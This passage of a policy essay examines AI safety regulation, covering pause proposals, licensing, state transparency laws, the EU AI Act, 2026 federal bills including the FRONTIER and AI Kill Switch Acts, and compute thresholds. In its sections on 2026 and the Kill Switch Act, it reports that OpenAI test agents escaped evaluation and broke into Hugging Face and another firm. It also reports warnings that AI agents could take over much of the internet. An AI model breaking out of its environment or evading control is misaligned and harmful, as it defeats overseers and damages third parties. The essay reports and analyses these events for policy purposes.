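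Finally, Cowen asked why a list of ways to restrain AI left out the most obvious one, ending government subsidies through military programmes, research grants and public universities. Defenders could say that they wanted to control a few dangerous projects, not slow the whole field. Still, it is odd that none of the twelve ideas would cut public support for more powerful models.

### From licences to published safety plans

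Over the next two years, the main policy groups emphasised licences less and transparency more. They asked that large developers publish a safety framework, let outsiders check whether they follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

Company staff helped make whistleblower protection a prominent demand. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter in 2024 asking the companies not to use contracts to silence criticism about risks. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking out.

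A lack of evidence partly explains the change. An official who grants licences needs a standard to judge applications against, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that adequate tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. Published frameworks and incident reports would help regulators learn what a good standard looks like. New evidence that AI was safer can't explain the change, because models became more capable throughout the period. The 2023 paper already included reporting and whistleblower protection, so advocates didn't invent them as a fallback after losing.

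But advocates did suffer political defeats. California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024 before signing a transparency law in 2025, and the Center for AI Policy, which had written a model licensing law, ran out of money. Tactics also mattered, because a duty to publish a plan costs companies less than licensing and is harder for opponents to portray as a government takeover. Political defeat probably explains why licensing became less prominent, while the 2023 order of steps explains what replaced it. If the lack of good tests had been the only obstacle, the groups would probably have kept licensing on their agenda as the next step and given some idea of when it should come.

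### Pauses and bans

Other groups thought licensing was too weak. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

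In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Such a ban reverses the usual burden of proof. A licensing system lets a company go ahead once it meets known conditions, whereas the 2025 statement would have everyone wait until scientists in general agree that it is safe, and it doesn't specify who decides when they do. Experts whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of millions may not reach a consensus for decades. Supporters would reply that this much disagreement about a risk of extinction is why nobody should go ahead.

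Researchers at MIRI have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how governments could delay the development of superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The US and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, bans some kinds of research and tracks chips to check compliance. The researchers admit that the treaty would take away the US's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They still favor it because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

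Support for strong limits extends well beyond groups with ties to effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping people in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

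The usual objection to the pause proposed in 2023, that nobody would have known what to do with the time, is fair about technical research but less so about politics. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But governments could have begun building tools for slowing AI down in 2023 without a powerful model to study. By July 2026, over a thousand laboratory employees were complaining that the world had no such tools.

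### The turn of 2026

For three years, companies had mostly left talk of a slowdown to campaigners. On June 4th 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude was now writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On July 21st, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training because of the incident.

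The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed a week later. Its signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that society may need more time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories ask for the ability to slow AI development later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, although Wang's article in the Stanford Review describes it as a call on the government to slow AI development. Someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake could consistently sign the letter, and some did. Dean Ball, a policy strategist at OpenAI, wrote that he did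 not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The number of signatories rose from 1,171 in an early version to 1,324 by early August, when Willison, a software developer, wrote about the letter. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening, when 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. By a rough estimate from LinkedIn, these were 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of the three workforces. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to effective altruism, was clearly over-represented, but half of the signatories worked elsewhere. Most laboratory employees did not sign, which could mean that they disagreed, had not heard of the letter or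 preferred to keep quiet.

Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted famous signatories who would not have backed a pause because the organisers asked only for preparation and said little about extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the organisers had conceded too much. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that "security measures", one of the things the organisers want time for, could contain machines that were improving themselves.

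In early September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to act without waiting for the federal government. It proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The letter's main request did not explain how competitors could lawfully make such an agreement, a problem that Muehlhauser's antitrust exemption would address.

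The heads of four leading laboratories then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12th. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went first. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents, as poorly controlled as OpenAI's, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps:

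1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman agreed and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

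None of this obliged anyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls would look like a bid for regulatory capture. He ignored the competitive pressure that made the companies want a common rule, but his dare is still a useful test of their sincerity on measures that would barely slow them down, such as admitting outside evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

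Amodei moved closer to binding rules in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Speed limits go well beyond the transparency rules of 2025. He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which separates him from PauseAI and MIRI. They doubt that anyone can build superintelligence safely with present methods, while he believes it can be done with more care.

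### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei himself had made a strong case against slowing down eight months earlier. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He argued that AI is too valuable economically and militarily for any government to give it up on trust, and he saw no way to enforce a promise. If he was right, a slowdown would leave the dangerous technology with a less scrupulous government, without making the world any safer from accidents.

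By September, he had come to treat the US lead as a limit on how far democracies could slow down. If American labs were eight months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese labs continued as before, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, and China would catch up after sixteen months. If the American labs stopped completely, China would catch up in eight. Nobody knows the size of the lead very precisely, so a government could easily slow down too much.

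Export controls on chips can extend that time. If they slowed Chinese laboratories by a quarter in this example, the lead would last 32 months instead of 16. Better security would also help, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. A crackdown on distillation, which Amodei also wants, would stop rivals from learning so much from American models. To the extent that Chinese laboratories learn this way, a slower American frontier would slow them too, so the simple calculation overstates how quickly a slowdown would use up the lead.

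A verified agreement would remove the limit altogether, since neither side would lose ground by slowing down. Ball suggests starting with the US and China alone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign anything that keeps it in second place permanently. He therefore proposes that the US use the threat of throttling to win a deal that binds both countries. The two replies are in some tension, because controls help to get China to negotiate, but a US government that insists on keeping them, as Amodei does, has less to offer in return.

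Each side would also need to know that the other was complying. The chip registers and cluster licences on Muehlhauser's list would also help with this, because a country that tracks its own large clusters could show its records to foreign inspectors. Research that makes training more efficient may need few chips, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect. The best available agreement might therefore limit the largest training runs for some years without stopping progress entirely.

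Advocates of a treaty also argue that if nobody can reliably control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains no advantage, and Chinese leaders have as much reason to fear it as American ones. This argument is powerful if both governments believe it, but according to Berkowitz, there was no sign in September of a similar change of mind in China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless urged the two governments to discuss the subject in their talks that month, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A reader of Amodei's January essay on the forum LessWrong argued that predicting whether countries can enforce a slowdown is about as hard as predicting whether engineers can make AI safe.

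The China objection is much weaker against most of the other rules on Muehlhauser's list. Incident reports and whistleblower protection take almost no time away from research, and security rules make it harder for China to catch up. Licences and safety tests could cause delays of weeks or months, depending on how quickly officials work.

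## How much of what they asked for has become law?

The less burdensome demands have fared best. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union goes somewhat further. None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before training or releasing a model. The only binding federal reporting rules in the United States lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress has been arguing over whether a national law should replace the states' laws.

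### Biden's executive order

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national security. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters. These requirements were close to the tracking on Muehlhauser's list, but the order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

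That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the reporting rules. RAND, which Matheny led, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. This is one of the better-documented cases of an organisation that received the movement's money influencing policy, although RAND has advised the government since the 1940s and didn't need Open Philanthropy to be heard.

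Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly but never finished the rule. Its AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Compliance with Trump's own order of June 2026 is voluntary. The order asks companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities and to provide access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

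### California's first attempt

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea, helped draft the bill and lobbies for it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety's action fund and Encode, take money from donors close to effective altruism. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power.

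Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, protection for whistleblowers and customer identity checks by operators of large computing clusters.

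Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It also no longer let the attorney general seek fines for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

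The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used and would apply strict standards even to the simplest functions of a large system. He agreed, however, that the state should act before a catastrophe.

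The first objection can't have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later also covers only large models and uses the same compute threshold. The main change was in what companies had to do.

### Two transparency laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on these ideas, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project has a strong personal tie to the movement through its co-founder Nick Beckstead, who had previously run Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Several technology trade groups opposed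 it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who warn of such risks, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can lawfully release a dangerous model if it has been honest about its safety framework and has followed it. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that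 requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode was among its supporters. By the time it passed the legislature in June 2025, the bill had lost its audit requirements and whistleblower protections. That version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

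Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups pressed New York Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill. She signed it in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced most of the text with California's approach. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

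### The European Union

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and did not deal directly with general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include them, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew wider attention to the gap. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to voluntary codes, which would have suited European developers such as Mistral, but the European Parliament insisted on binding rules.

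Under the final AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

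These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than a single violation could cost in California. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

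### The first attempts at preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to preempt, or override, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

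Safety groups had campaigned against the ban, and Amodei wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology moving this quickly. Other opponents included 40 state attorneys general, many Republican governors, child safety campaigners, and musicians who wanted to keep state protections against AI imitations of their voices. Because the opposition was so broad, the vote is weak evidence of effective altruism's influence.

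Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act.

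### The Great American AI Act

These attempts would have removed state rules without putting much in their place. On June 4th 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that paired preemption with federal duties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), their Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

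The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Private auditors would have checked the companies twice a year, or whenever the head of CAISI asked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the auditors would have had to refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that no federal agency could have vetoed a model's release.

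Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ten days later, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

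Two safety groups objected for different reasons. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. He told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake", because states had protected people while Congress stalled. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". His position would allow a deal if the federal duties were strong enough, whereas Carson's argument applies to almost any preemption.

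### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23rd Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as part of the same framework. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited that week's news of the OpenAI breakout.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would place more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with substantial revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register their owners and hire an outside auditor every year.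 Those that have spent at least $10 billion would have to hire a second kind of auditor, licensed by the government.

The ordinary auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, so the licensed auditor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. The bill considers them good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard may be less strict than it sounds, because a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass despite the possible $10 trillion accident in the earlier example, which had an expected cost of $10 billion.

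If the licensed auditor finds a problem, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to report, but none for rejecting the auditor's advice. The department might still require some corrections through its own rules. Auditors who find an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model, including its training and internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in court. Fines could reach $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could face ten years in prison. This is the strongest federal power in either Obernolte–Trahan text, and it is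 new since the June draft. It differs from licensing because a company could go ahead until an official found an imminent danger. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would protect companies from improvised orders.

In some ways, the FRONTIER Act is tougher than California's SB 53. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill would count any loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face within three days of learning of it. But the bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protection.

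The bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the draft would, but permanently. Its preemption covers transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, the three areas in which the bill creates federal duties. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes this as matching preemption to the functions the act would occupy. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. California's whistleblower rules would probably also survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

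ARI, Carson's group, welcomed some of the changes but raised three remaining problems. Preemption would start immediately while the market for licensed auditors took years to develop, loose drafting might also block state laws that protect patients and consumers, and preemption would never expire. (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still gave its length as three years, which was true only of the June draft.)

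The bill's text supports much of this criticism. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an auditor. Even if the department issued that licence on day 180, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. Safety frameworks would not be due for a year. The bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations but doesn't define "new". A court might decide that this spares laws already in force.

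Preemption would also protect developers that have no duties under the act. No state could require a company whose model fell below the compute threshold to disclose how it handles catastrophic risks. States also couldn't require developers to get outside approval related to catastrophic risk before training or releasing a model, which rules out the licensing that some advocates wanted in 2023. A state could perhaps still ban unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban isn't about disclosure, auditing or reporting.

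Safety groups' choice depends largely on whether they expect more from the states or from Congress. The states have passed all the binding US frontier safety rules now in force, but both governors insisted on removing the strongest duties. The FRONTIER Act would restore outside audits and add emergency powers, but it would rule out experiments that a future state legislature might have tried. Delaying preemption until the federal audits had begun would meet one of ARI's objections with little downside for the public.

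### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Muehlhauser had wanted a switch for data centres and training runs, but the bill deals mainly with systems already in use.

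The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13th, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the hack did not inspire the bill, though it helped to publicise it. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

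The bill might not have covered the hack. It applies to technology that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were under internal evaluation when they escaped. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the models left their closed environment, and the homeland security secretary could widen the definition of covered technology, but a bill about rogue AI should not leave this in doubt. The secretary could also act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act on an impending one. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to settle how the two departments' powers fit together.

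Neither bill was close to passing in the autumn. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but thought regulation might take a while. In November, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

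Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, were a large obstacle. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate", Roll Call reported. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their own bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to run a programme to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

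### Demands and duties compared

| Demand | California and New York | European Union | FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release a model | No | No | No; only some auditors need a licence |
| Published safety framework | Yes; New York from January 2027 | The code of practice calls for one, mainly for the regulator | Yes |
| Outside audit | No; removed from both laws | The code expects outside testing, with exceptions | Yes |
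| Incident reports | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Yes | Within 72 hours (FRONTIER) or 15 days (Kill Switch) |
| Whistleblower protection | California only | Yes, under general EU law | No; dropped after the June draft |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Yes, in both |
| Tracking of chips or large clusters | No; SB 1047 would have required customer checks | No | No |
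| Pause or ban on superintelligence | No | No | No |

Most of the demands that succeeded had support from outside the movement, and many companies were already doing what the new laws required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before California made this compulsory. Some large developers also wanted a predictable standard, and unions, consumer groups and parents had their own reasons to want more openness from AI companies. Because so many groups wanted the same rules, it is impossible to tell from their adoption alone which groups mattered.

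The demands that established companies resisted are more informative, and most of them failed. SB 1047's duty of care was lost when the bill was vetoed, Hochul removed New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and audit requirements were dropped from both state laws. If the movement's groups controlled policy as completely as some critics suggest, these provisions should have survived.

Still, the groups clearly influenced which bills lawmakers considered. They formally sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and SB 1047 probably wouldn't have taken anything like its final form without them. That bill's failure led to the expert report behind SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 almost word for word. Borrowed text is better evidence of influence than people's past jobs, because anyone can compare the documents. But it doesn't show that Congress would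 otherwise have ignored the subject, particularly after the summer of 2026.

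## Does the amount of computing power show which models are dangerous?

Lawmakers have copied each other's compute threshold as well as each other's definitions. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since used the same number. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), most supporters of SB 1047 saw the figure as a rough proxy that would catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Training compute can be used to predict fairly well how capable a large general-purpose model will be, but it is a much poorer guide to how much harm the model could do.

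### Why advocates chose computing power

Besides skilled staff, a developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that this makes computing power a particularly good point for governments to intervene. Large training runs are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell or rent the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations used in training.

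Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, but they can test a model only once it exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, one of whom works for PauseAI, add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that testers may miss dangers they did not think to look for. They want compute to be the trigger for a pause because a compute limit applies before training and does not require anyone to name the danger in advance.

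Compute also correlates with ability, at least among models of the same kind. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes the correlation as strong. It also notes that training one of the largest models costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares small developers. This helps advocates answer the complaint that safety rules crush start-ups.

### Where each law draws the line

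The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. The American texts differ mainly in what they add to the compute test.

| Rule | Training compute | Added tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but regulators can designate other models |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million |
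| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act since March 2026, Illinois SB 315 and the Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 | Largely follow California's wording |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 | Over three years, "large" means revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

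Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposed testing programme at the Energy Department would also use the 10^26 threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Biden's order separately covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

In the EU, exceeding the computing threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. California's law applies its computing threshold without these exceptions.

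SB 1047's $100 million cost test addressed critics' objection that ordinary companies would one day pass 10^26 operations as computing got cheaper. But as prices fall, a training run that the law once covered will eventually cost less than $100 million and no longer be covered, even though it is no safer.

Revenue tests can also miss developers of advanced models. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would escape the main duties in SB 53, even if it had one of the most advanced models in the world. It also would not count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both the revenue and the spending.

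### A model just under the line

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model learns from tokens, which are fragments of words or other data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to improve the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only those.

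Training a model with a trillion active parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the law would cover it. A third more text is unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous.

Every numerical limit has borderline cases like this, but here it is also unclear what to count. The codified text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and developers now use it heavily to improve reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that this later training took 10 to 20 per cent of total computing power. If the 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the example covers only the first stage, a 10 per cent share for later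 training makes the total exactly 10^26, which is still not "greater than" the threshold. With a 20 per cent share, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases for counting training compute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute for writing the data should count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some work happens twice. A future model might keep learning after release, in which case nearly all its computing could count as training. States might answer these questions differently, so a law could cover a model in one state but not in the next. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method gave the lower total.

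Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and the US have both relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Compute is easy to verify in principle, but regulators have not yet built a system to do it.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

As researchers find better methods, they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for language models had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years:

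10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The model would then fall far below the thresholds in the American laws and only just above the EU's. This estimate is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put the two-year figure between about 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Its data also ended in 2023, before reasoning models became widespread, so the current pace may be quite different.

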